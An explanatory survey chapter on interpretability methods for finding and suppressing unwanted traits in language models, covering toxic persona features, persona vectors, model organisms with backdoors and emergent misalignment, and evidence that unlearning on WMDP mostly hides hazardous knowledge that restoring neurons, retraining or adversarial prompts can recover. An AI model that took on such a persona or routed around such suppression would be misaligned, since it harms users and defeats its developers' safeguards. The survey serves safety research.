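A positive α amplifies the feature, and a negative α suppresses it. Suppression by steering differs from ablation because it applies the same shift whether or not the feature is active. Suppose fine-tuning has raised a feature's activation from 0 to 2 on some tokens and left it at 0 on the others. Ablation sets it to 0 everywhere. Steering with α = −2 also cancels it where it is active, but shifts the activations by −2 along d on all the other tokens, which can have other effects.

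The researchers gave the name "toxic persona" to the feature that most strongly pushed the original model towards misalignment. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the technical paper on this work, the training documents that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreak prompts, those meant to change how the model represents the assistant's persona activated it most. The researchers concluded that the feature represents a kind of character with consistent traits rather than a single trait. This would explain why training a model on bad advice about cars could lead it to suggest bank robbery, since the training made it act like a character who would give both kinds of advice.

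Steering against the toxic persona reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, and steering towards it produced misaligned answers in the original model. General damage to the model could explain the first result, but it would probably not make a well-behaved model recommend crimes. The researchers also checked whether answers remained coherent and limited the steering strength accordingly, since steering too strongly in any direction makes a model's output incoherent.

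The toxic persona was the most influential of several misaligned persona features, so suppressing it alone may leave others in place. The researchers' method of choosing candidates could also have missed some features, because a feature that was already active before fine-tuning might start to affect answers in a new way without becoming much more active. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) instead uses attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular answer.

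Ordinary retraining also worked for the model trained on insecure code, where 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce misaligned answers to zero on OpenAI's test. Retraining is therefore an easier alternative to suppressing a feature, since it needs little data and no autoencoder. But the image classifiers that Min and colleagues tested also appeared clean after brief retraining, and their backdoors returned easily, so a low score after 120 examples does not show that the model has lost the persona.

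### Persona vectors

A large sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, most of them irrelevant to any one trait. With persona vectors, developers don't have to search through these features, because they start from a description of the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automated procedure can derive the vector from that description alone.

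Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), working with Anthropic, developed the method in *Persona Vectors*. A language model writes pairs of instructions, one telling the target model to show the trait and the other telling it not to, along with questions that might bring the trait out. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the researchers calculate

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it.

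The researchers tested this on three traits, evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make things up, in two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on various datasets, some containing flawed answers, and measured how far each model's activations had moved along each vector. This movement correlated strongly (0.76 to 0.97) with how much the fine-tuned model showed the trait. Developers could therefore use the vectors to detect when training changes a model's character.

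Subtracting a multiple of the harmful vector v while the model ran weakened the unwanted trait, but stronger steering also lowered MMLU scores. Chen and colleagues got better results by adding v during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards.

To see why this can work, suppose that fitting a set of bad examples requires an activation of 3 along the "evil" direction, and that the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to produce the 3. If the developers add the 3 themselves during training, the weights don't need to change to produce it, and the activation returns to 0 when the developers stop. The researchers call this preventive steering. It limited the growth of the traits and did less harm to MMLU scores than steering the finished model.

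### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. Instead of supplying the unwanted direction during training, they removed it. The method has three steps:

1. Find directions that may represent unwanted concepts, using either a sparse autoencoder or the main directions along which fine-tuning changes the activations. Inspect the texts associated with each one and choose those to block.
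2. Fine-tune the original model while projecting out the chosen directions on every pass. If the columns of V are the chosen directions, made perpendicular to one another and of length one, each activation x becomes x′ = x − VVᵀx.
3. Stop projecting when training ends, and use the model normally.

During training, later layers receive no signal along the blocked directions. The gradients that update the weights also pass through the projection, so training doesn't push earlier layers to write along those directions at that point, and the model has to learn the task some other way. The finished model needs no extra code, unlike a model that developers have to keep steering.

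The researchers applied the method to models with 24 and 32 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on insecure code. It reduced misaligned answers to general questions about tenfold without changing the training data, and the models still learned to write insecure code as well as they would have without it. The method also worked on two multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading cue accompanied the right answer throughout training.

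This result is consistent with that of Coalson and Hong, whose model learned to refuse along new directions after they blocked the old ones. They trained their model directly on refusals, whereas the insecure-code examples included no misaligned answers to general questions. Misalignment was only one way for the model to become more likely to write insecure code, so when it was blocked, the model could learn another. If the training data had contained malicious advice on every subject, blocking a few directions would probably have achieved much less.

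Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning and preventive steering can also overlap. Suppose a well-behaved model's activations average −2 along the "evil" direction. Projecting out that direction moves them to 0, which is the same kind of push towards evil that preventive steering applies on purpose. Using a projection that keeps the average instead, as described earlier for ablation in general, would show how much of the benefit comes from removing information and how much from the push.

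Both methods need to be in place before the harmful training. A developer who wants to use Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning may have to fine-tune once to see what goes wrong and then start again from the original model. That is reasonable for a short fine-tuning run, but repeating a long one takes a lot of compute.

### Finding the neurons that fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning leaves a model with the same neurons as before, so developers can compare each one directly with its earlier version. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap use this comparison to search for hidden behaviours without training a sparse autoencoder. They did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program and published it in November 2026.

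They treat each neuron as a small steering vector that activates automatically, because its output always pushes the residual stream along the same line. To learn what a neuron does, they look at the passages that activate it most, an automatically written description, and a reading of its output vector. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search then picks the relevant neurons.

Neurons chosen this way steered models about as well as vectors trained for steering. They were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but generally better than keyword or similarity searches.

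Shone and Dunlap then compared fine-tuned models with their base versions. They used model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. Some had backdoors, and some had emergent misalignment. Others had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by another model even though the text never mentions the trait. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours from the weights. (The study also covers unlearning, where most of the methods tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.)

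They also found that fine-tuning tends to reuse functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. This fits OpenAI's account, in which training on bad advice strengthens a character the model had already learned from its pretraining text. It is also a reason for developers to be careful with ablation, because a neuron that now contributes to a planted behaviour probably still performs its original function, and ablating it removes both. Anyone who has the base model could instead restore the neuron's original weights, which would undo the change while keeping the original function.

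### Whether test models make the search too easy

Nearly all the evidence on emergent misalignment comes from models fine-tuned on a single kind of example. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such training leaves unusually obvious traces in a model's activations. They gave a fine-tuned model and its original version the same random text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, and compared the activations on the first few tokens. When they added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, it wrote text resembling the fine-tuning data.

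The method worked on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers had trained them in several ways, including on false facts and on data that causes emergent misalignment. Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted because every training example was about the same subject, which made that subject constantly active instead of teaching the models when it was relevant. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces.

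The researchers warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training, such as base models trained into chat assistants. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) makes the related point that how easily researchers can interpret a model organism depends strongly on its training method. An unwanted trait that develops during months of varied training would probably be much harder to find by comparing activations before and after training, since many other things would also have changed.

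This weakens the evidence on finding components more than the evidence on suppressing them. Researchers can still use steering to test whether a toxic persona affects the answers, however they found it. But a method that succeeds on a model organism may fail to produce good candidates in a real case. A fairer test would mix the harmful examples with a large amount of ordinary data, then check that the flaw is still there and that the search still finds it.

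### Whether single neurons are the right units

The case for sparse autoencoders rests on the view that neurons mix too many features to be edited directly. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) argued that this view was mistaken. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had previously helped develop the theory of superposition.

Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. According to the Hindustan Times, it also responds to pool tables, but not to the face of a dobermann. He thinks most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things come to respond to related things as they learn. For example, one language-model neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

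He also blames the design of early networks. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata found that 99–100% of them were after later improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data.

His evidence on language models is less complete. Neurons in many recent models can have positive or negative activations, and he counts each sign separately, as a "pole". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In GPT-2 XL, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. A 2023 OpenAI project interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

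Zvi Mowshowitz, who discussed the essay in his newsletter, thezvi, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and the later one counts poles. The 70% figure is at least for the same model. With 500 neurons, chance would normally move it by only about four points either way, so the larger uncertainty is about what counts as one meaning.

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look mixed to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

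Nanda also doubts that partly understanding each neuron guarantees a complete picture. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A developer reading the two descriptions would have no reason to ablate either.

Two studies published in November 2026 support parts of Cammarata's case. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper, that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. They also allow for neurons with more than one use, such as one for Colorado that is occasionally used for tornadoes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

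Despite that 1% figure, ablating a neuron can affect more than one subject. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose one clear function is to add the name "John", both when the model names the author of the fourth Gospel and when it names John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. A developer who ablated this neuron to make the model less useful to hackers would also make the model worse at naming the author of the Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John", so reading it wouldn't reveal this side effect.

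If Cammarata is right, developers could skip the sparse autoencoder and ablate neurons directly. This would avoid the autoencoder's reconstruction error, in which part of a concept could survive, and developers could build the edit into the stored weights. But he does not expect to find a single component behind each bad behaviour. He thinks "deception" is only a starting point, and that the components behind deceptive behaviour have a finer structure that researchers will have to map. He also suggests that mapping a whole network may be easier than searching it for one vague concept, because each neuron researchers explain helps them interpret the others. On this view, developers should do much of the mapping before they choose what to ablate.

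If Nanda is right, a list of neuron descriptions can help developers choose what to ablate but can't show that nothing dangerous remains. Developers would have to test combinations of neurons as well as single ones, and there are far too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs. Developers would also have to judge the edit by the model's behaviour, including on inputs unrelated to the neurons' main functions, because the neurons might have a rare second use that matters there.

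The best direct comparison so far favours ablating features over neurons. In the SHIFT experiments, Marks and colleagues also ablated neurons, which they chose by their effect on gender, using balanced data that SHIFT did not use. Ablating neurons gave about half the improvement that ablating features did in Pythia-70M, and none in Gemma-2-2B. But these are small models, and Cammarata expects neurons to be more specialised in larger ones. The concept of gender may also be spread over more neurons than the researchers ablated. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally had a recognisable connection to the fact. Repeating the SHIFT comparison in a large model would be a better guide to which unit to ablate than measuring the share of neurons with a single meaning. The experiment would need to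 ablate as many neurons as it takes to remove the bias, and use a retain set to measure the side effects.

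## Checking whether unlearned models have lost hazardous knowledge

Hazardous knowledge, such as how to break into a computer network, is a risk even when it doesn't affect a model's answers, unlike a bias or a persona. As long as the knowledge stays in the weights, a user may find a way past the model's refusals and extract it. Developers therefore want unlearning to remove the knowledge itself. Removal is hard to verify, because a model that has lost a fact can give the same wrong answer as one that still has the fact but fails to state it.

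### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The test has 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. It cost over $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

The questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge because a public list of dangerous questions would help attackers. They cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. The cybersecurity questions, for example, follow the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to what the attacker does after breaking in. The researchers mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, because a model that forgot it would be less useful to people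 preventing harm.

WMDP also includes collections of text to forget and to retain, as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes. Developers use these texts for unlearning and WMDP's questions to measure the result.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. They are more careful about high scores, since a model may know many separate facts but be unable to combine them into the steps of an attack. Later work has mostly challenged the claim about low scores.

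### How RMU disrupts activations

The same paper introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It trains a model to have meaningless activations on hazardous text and unchanged activations on other text. Developers pick a layer, a random vector u of length one and a large number c, and then adjust the weights to minimise

average |h − c·u|² on the forget texts + α × average |h − h₀|² on the retain texts.

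Here h is the layer's activation at a token, h₀ is the original model's activation there, and α sets how much the retain texts count. Suppose two hazardous passages originally produce activations of (3, 1) and (1, 4), and c·u is (12, 16). If training succeeds completely, both passages produce (12, 16), so later layers can no longer distinguish them.

Li and colleagues reported that RMU greatly reduced WMDP scores and mostly preserved general ability. They tried to recover the knowledge with linear probes and adversarial attacks, but neither worked.

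*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that RMU lowers scores mostly by flooding the residual stream with noise. It attributes the rest of the effect to a deeper change, because some knowledge stays inaccessible even after researchers remove the noise.

### What a score of 25% can mean

A model that guesses on four-option questions will get about 25% right. WMDP has 1,987 questions on cybersecurity, so luck would normally move a guesser's score by only about two percentage points either way. A score of 26% therefore looks like a complete lack of knowledge.

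It could also come from a model that knows a great deal. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and something blocks a share b of those answers and leaves the model to guess. Its expected score is

k(1 − b) + [1 − k(1 − b)] ÷ 4.

With k = 0.6 and nothing blocked, the score is 70%. It drops to 25% if unlearning removes all of the knowledge (k = 0), or if unlearning leaves the knowledge intact but blocks every answer (b = 1). More questions of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases, because the score depends only on k(1 − b).

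A different way of scoring can help. In the standard test, the model sees four answers labelled A to D and picks a letter. Researchers can instead remove the letters and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the text of each answer. The following figures are invented, for the question of which planet is closest to the Sun:

| Answer | Probability of the letter | Probability of the text |
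|---|---|---|
| A. Venus | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| B. Mercury | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| C. Mars | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| D. Earth | 0.23 | 0.03 |

The model has kept some information that favours the right answer, because it gives "Mercury" about ten times the probability of any other answer. It still gets the question wrong when it answers by letter, and its choice of letter looks like a guess.

Scoring answers by the probability of their text puts long answers at a disadvantage unless researchers correct for length, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer can also rank first because it is worded more naturally than the others, even in a model that lacks knowledge of the subject.

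### Twenty-three models scored by text

Shone and Dunlap scored 23 public checkpoints by text. These checkpoints are saved versions of models that developers had trained to forget WMDP's cybersecurity material. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), the models appeared to have forgotten it on the standard test, because their accuracy fell towards the level of guessing while their general performance held up.

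Of the 23 models, 14 still gave the right answer the highest text probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. A model with no relevant knowledge should do this on about a quarter of the questions, so luck can't explain the result.

Clues in the wording of the answer options might explain part of the result. Some questions that the original model answered correctly are easy to guess from these clues, which a model could still use after losing the knowledge. Scoring a data-filtered model on the same questions would show how much the clues help. They are unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because the researchers also found signs of the blocked knowledge inside the models.

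### Noise on cybersecurity text

The methods with the best results on the standard test work much like a backdoor, where the trigger is the whole subject of cybersecurity and the triggered behaviour is failure to answer. After unlearning, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text than before, but stayed only weakly active on other text. Their output disrupts the model's calculation of the answer. This is a side effect of training, and the model isn't deliberately pretending to be ignorant.

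Unlearning with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the model's activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, says that removing this direction raised the share of questions on which the model ranked the right answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. The shift had therefore caused most of the loss in accuracy.

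That result also suggests that more than 14 models kept their knowledge. If the researchers calculated these shares over the questions that the original models had answered correctly, then the K-FADE and CUT models fell below the halfway mark and did not count among the 14, even though they still retained most of the answers.

The benchmark's design may favour this kind of blocking. The forget texts can't contain every fact that the questions ask about, so a method that deleted only what those texts teach would leave the model's other cybersecurity knowledge in place, and the score might stay high. Disrupting everything that resembles cybersecurity lowers the score on all the questions. Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap suspect a technique that truly erased the dangerous information might do badly on the current tests. They also doubt that a finished model can completely forget cybersecurity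 knowledge that was missing from the forget texts.

### Suppression in the late layers

Four other methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) left a different pattern, in which the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers and the late layers then suppressed it. Gradient ascent trains a model to predict the forget texts badly, and NPO and SimNPO are more restrained versions of it. TAR is meant to make unlearning withstand later fine-tuning.

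These methods acted on neurons that were already active on all kinds of text. They raised those neurons' activations by 3 to 50 times, and TAR raised some by hundreds of times, according to 凤凰网. As a result, the damage spread to text unrelated to cybersecurity. A developer who wants the model to stay useful has reason to prefer noise that appears only on cybersecurity text, though neither mechanism removes the knowledge.

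### Restoring a few dozen neurons

Shone and Dunlap then tested whether the changed neurons were responsible for the wrong answers. In several of the models, they returned a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning and left the rest of the edited model alone. Some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. Restoring neurons chosen at random had almost no effect.

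This control is like the random-component control, but it compares the effects of restoring parts of the model rather than damaging them. It rules out the possibility that restoring any small part of the original model would have helped.

The restored neurons came from the original model, but they are unlikely to have brought back knowledge that unlearning had deleted, because there were so few of them. In Shone and Dunlap's companion study, making a model get a single fact wrong required changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. A few dozen neurons could easily contain a mechanism that blocks the answers to many separate questions, but they could hardly contain the answers themselves.

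The restoration is useful for diagnosis but much less of a concern as an attack, because it requires the original weights, and anyone who has those already has a model with the knowledge intact.

In the companion study, researchers changed the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, and the model then named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Borges was also a Latin American writer, so the answer fits the clues that remained. A model that has really lost a fact may therefore give a confident and plausible wrong answer rather than go silent or produce nonsense.

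The researchers tested 23 checkpoints of open models and none of Anthropic's commercial systems. They did not measure whether any of the models could give an attacker real help. Picking the right answer from four is easier than producing it unprompted, and much easier than carrying out an attack. Inc. Russia adds that the study doesn't prove complete removal is impossible, because the results concern particular models and methods.

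Other white-box audits, which examine a model's activations as well as its answers, have also found knowledge remaining in models whose answers had been suppressed. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) notes that reasoning models are especially likely to leave traces of such knowledge in their intermediate steps.

### Retraining on some facts to test others

In an ordinary relearning test, the fine-tuning data may itself teach the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem without training a data-filtered model for comparison. Their test has four steps:

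1. Choose a set of facts of the same kind, none of which anyone could guess from the others.
2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on some of the facts.
4. Test it on the rest.

Suppose the facts are the birth years of 1,000 little-known people. Training the model on 800 of them gives it no information about the other 200. If its accuracy on those 200 rises well above guessing, the information must have survived in the weights. Guo and colleagues used the same reasoning in their relearning test on athletes.

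For information learned in pretraining, fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy that the models had before unlearning. This figure applies to the unlearning methods available in 2024, which had mostly made the information harder to reach.

The percentage of accuracy a model recovers after retraining can overstate how much knowledge it has recovered, because some correct answers come from guessing. If a model scored 80% on four-option questions before unlearning and 70.4% after retraining, it has recovered 88% of its original accuracy. But guessing every answer would score 25%, which is already 31% of the original accuracy. Counting only the accuracy above guessing, the model has recovered (70.4 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25), or about 83%, which is still most of the knowledge.

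Deeb and Roger also warn about tests in which researchers fine-tune a model on new facts and then try to remove them. Their results suggest that such tests can make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining, which is where most of a real model's hazardous knowledge comes from. Invented facts are convenient for these tests because researchers know exactly when the model learned them.

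The test works best for arbitrary, unrelated facts. Much hazardous knowledge is connected, so a model that regains a missing step of a procedure after retraining on the others may have inferred that step rather than retained it. A negative result is also weaker evidence than a positive one, because different training data or a longer run might have recovered the knowledge.

### When suppression is enough

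The risk from hazardous knowledge left in a model depends on what an attacker can do to the model. Someone who can use it only through a company's website can't restore disabled neurons or retrain the weights, so a model that never produces the knowledge is as safe against them as one that doesn't contain it.

Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for models of this kind. If the company lets customers fine-tune a model, it can apply unlearning again before serving the fine-tuned version. The company can also keep the original model and give access to approved users, such as security professionals or virologists. This is valuable in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same knowledge.

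Suppression also adds a barrier separate from refusal. A jailbreak may get past a model's refusal, but the model will still fail to answer if the subject of the request disrupts its calculations. Adding this barrier to a finished model is far cheaper for a developer than training another one.

Suppression has to hold up against adversarial prompts as well as ordinary test questions, and there is reason to doubt that it does. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models appeared to have forgotten information on standard tests, but could still be made to recall information when the researchers altered the questions and used strategic prompts. A company that relies on suppression should therefore test it by having people or programs try to get around it.

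Suppression gives little protection once an attacker has the weights, whether stolen or published by the developer. It may also be insufficient when a company has to remove personal data or trade secrets from a model trained on them. Inc. Russia points out that a change in the model's behaviour does not confirm that the information is gone.

For these cases, developers need to remove the knowledge itself. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a forum post, argues that good removal techniques would let developers train one model and then derive versions with different knowledge. The argument extends to skills, because most skills depend on information, as writing Python depends on knowing its syntax. The post limits this claim to models that can't work out the missing information themselves, which becomes harder to ensure as models get better at reasoning.

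### Methods that aim for removal

Several newer methods try to erase knowledge rather than suppress it. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, use features to decide how to edit the weights, and report that this removes concepts more precisely and reliably. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* has the same aim, on the grounds that apparent forgetting is often suppression. Retraining a model on some of the facts it was meant to lose, then testing it on the others, is a good way to check whether such a method has worked.

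Clamping features, as in *Don't Forget It!*, is designed to suppress hazardous knowledge. When a chosen feature becomes active, code that runs with the model sets it to a negative value. The paper reports that its version preserves harmless knowledge better than earlier clamping methods and RMU do. This makes it a candidate for models that people use through a company's website, but the original weights still contain the hazardous knowledge.

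The most promising way to remove knowledge that a model has already learned is to train a replacement model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses a model whose unwanted ability has been suppressed as a teacher. A student model starts with random weights and learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The teacher may still have the suppressed ability, but the student learns only what the outputs reveal.

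The experiments used two kinds of small model, one trained on Korean and English and the other on arithmetic and English. The researchers suppressed an ability using three methods, including RMU, and distilled each suppressed model into a new student model. They then ran relearning tests on the suppressed models, the students and data-filtered models. The students resisted relearning better than the suppressed models.

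Distillation has an advantage over filtering the original training data because developers don't have to find every unwanted document. The students learned from the same mixture of texts as the original models, including the Korean ones, but they copied the teacher's output rather than the texts themselves. However, each student trained for as many steps as the original had in pretraining, which would be extremely expensive for a large model.

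In 14 of the 23 checkpoints, the output probabilities still favoured the text of the right answer. A student model trained to match those probabilities would probably learn some of the hazardous knowledge. A model that is safe enough to serve to users may therefore be unsafe to distil, and before distilling it, developers should score it by the probabilities it gives to the text of each answer.

Data filtering avoids the need for unlearning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) shows that filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents reduces unwanted ability by the same amount with less harm to wanted ability. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering reduced ability in the unwanted subject as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000. The effect grew with training compute. Filtering was also ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning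 than a leading unlearning method.

The drawback of filtering training data is that developers must decide what to leave out before they train, and the resulting model lacks that knowledge for every user. A removable module could let developers produce versions with and without the knowledge from one training run. Anthropic reports that models with such modules deleted resisted relearning about as well as models trained on filtered data.

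## Training dangerous knowledge into removable modules

A removable module is a set of parts of the model that developers reserve before training. They steer the dangerous knowledge into the module during training and delete the module afterwards.

Developers steer the knowledge by changing how the model learns from each text. A training step starts with the forward pass, in which the model predicts each token. In the backward pass, the training program calculates a gradient for every weight, which shows how the prediction error would change if that weight changed. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Normally every text can adjust every weight, so knowledge of viruses may end up anywhere in the network. Gradient routing blocks or weakens some of the adjustments, depending on what the text is about.

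Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed it into Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, into Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM). The methods differ in which parts of the model make the prediction and which parts learn from the error:

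| Method | Text | Active parts | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Dangerous | All | All, but on selected tokens the original neurons in certain layers learn little, nothing or in reverse |
| Gradient routing | General or unlabelled | All | All |
| SGTM | Dangerous | All | Only the reserved heads and neurons |
| SGTM | General | All except the reserved parts | All except the reserved parts |
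| SGTM | Unlabelled | All | All |
| GRAM | Dangerous | General weights and the module for that subject | The module always, the general weights some of the time |
| GRAM | General | General weights, sometimes with one random module | All active parts |
| GRAM | Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, developers delete the neurons they added for gradient routing, or set SGTM's reserved heads and neurons to zero. With GRAM, they delete the module for each subject that a group of users shouldn't have access to.

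### Removing forests from children's stories

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model that they trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was the 20% of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. Their procedure, Expand-Route-Ablate, has three steps:

1. Add new neurons to certain layers before training starts.
2. Train on all the stories. On selected tokens in the forget stories, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, possibly below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
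3. Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

The researchers retrained each model on 64 forget stories to see how much ability returned. When they had labelled every forget story, data filtering was the most robust method. After they corrected for the general damage caused by deletion, Expand-Route-Ablate was only about as robust as RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text.

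Expand-Route-Ablate did much better when labels were missing. The researchers left some forget stories unlabelled and treated them as ordinary stories, as a developer with an imperfect classifier would. The method then removed more of the ability than any other, including filtering, and kept that lead after retraining. But the model also became worse at the remaining stories, and the more text the researchers routed, the worse it became.

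### Absorption

Gradient routing can beat filtering even though both depend on the same labels. Cloud and colleagues explain this by absorption, in which unlabelled dangerous text still mainly trains the part of the model that developers will delete. They propose that the reserved neurons first learn about the subject from labelled text. Those neurons are also active on unlabelled text about the subject and help predict it, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

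The size of the effect depends on how well the reserved neurons predict. With the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, the gradient on that token's logit has size 1 − p. Suppose an unlabelled sentence about a virus appears late in training, and the general weights alone would give the correct next token a probability of 0.2, so the gradient would be 0.8. If the reserved neurons raise the probability to 0.9, the gradient shrinks to 0.1, and the general weights get an eighth of the training signal.

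A filtered model has no such protection. Filtering removes the labelled texts before training, so no other part of the network has already learned the subject when the model trains on dangerous texts the filter missed. The full error on those texts then updates the general weights.

In a harder test of the effect, Cloud and colleagues labelled only one word. They trained a 303-million-parameter model on web text and routed the token "California" to a single number in the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Sacramento" and "Los", although the researchers had not routed any of them. Adding to that number made the model write about California.

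The reserved part has to be active on unlabelled text for absorption to work. An older design called DEMix gives each domain its own set of MLP blocks, called an expert, and uses only one expert at a time. When Cloud and colleagues tried it with incomplete labels, the unlabelled forest stories went to the general expert, which learned about forests from them. Deleting the forest expert then made the model better at forest stories, because that expert had trained on far less text than the general one.

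### A disputed relearning test

Cloud and colleagues also applied gradient routing to a larger, 0.7-billion-parameter model. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on a set of biology texts from WMDP and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion severely damaged the model's general performance.

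Cloud and colleagues repaired the model with 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text. They then retrained it for 20 steps on two WMDP texts and recorded the lowest loss it reached. At that point, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology texts, but only 0.03 above on web text. They took the difference as evidence of robust removal.

A critic objected that the two kinds of retraining were not comparable, because the repair used many different web texts while the biology retraining repeated the same two texts. The weaker recovery in biology could therefore reflect poorer training material instead of lost knowledge. Cloud and colleagues had taken the two-text test from an earlier study of unlearning, which explains the choice but doesn't answer the objection. The objection doesn't affect their finding that the neurons held more than the 20 routed tokens, since the biology loss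 rose almost as much when they left those tokens out of the calculation. It was unclear how hard the knowledge would be to relearn until Shilov and colleagues ran a far longer test.

### How much leaks into the rest of the model

SGTM blocks updates more strictly than the original method. Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the outputs of neurons in a few layers, which still let dangerous text change some of the weights that were meant to stay clean and distorted the gradients reaching earlier parts of the network. On dangerous text, Shilov and colleagues calculate all the gradients normally, then set those for the general weights to zero in every layer. They also turn the reserved parts off during training on general text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.

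The researchers first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model that they trained on English and Spanish stories. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. They had translated the stories themselves, so they knew the language of each one and could hide as many labels as they liked.

This let them measure leakage, the share of unlabelled Spanish text that in effect trains the general weights. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded how well each one predicted Spanish. In one SGTM run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was therefore 0.965 ÷ 144, or about 0.7%. Leakage for a filtered model is 100% by definition,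 because every Spanish token the filter misses trains the general weights.

Leakage stayed at or below 2% as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

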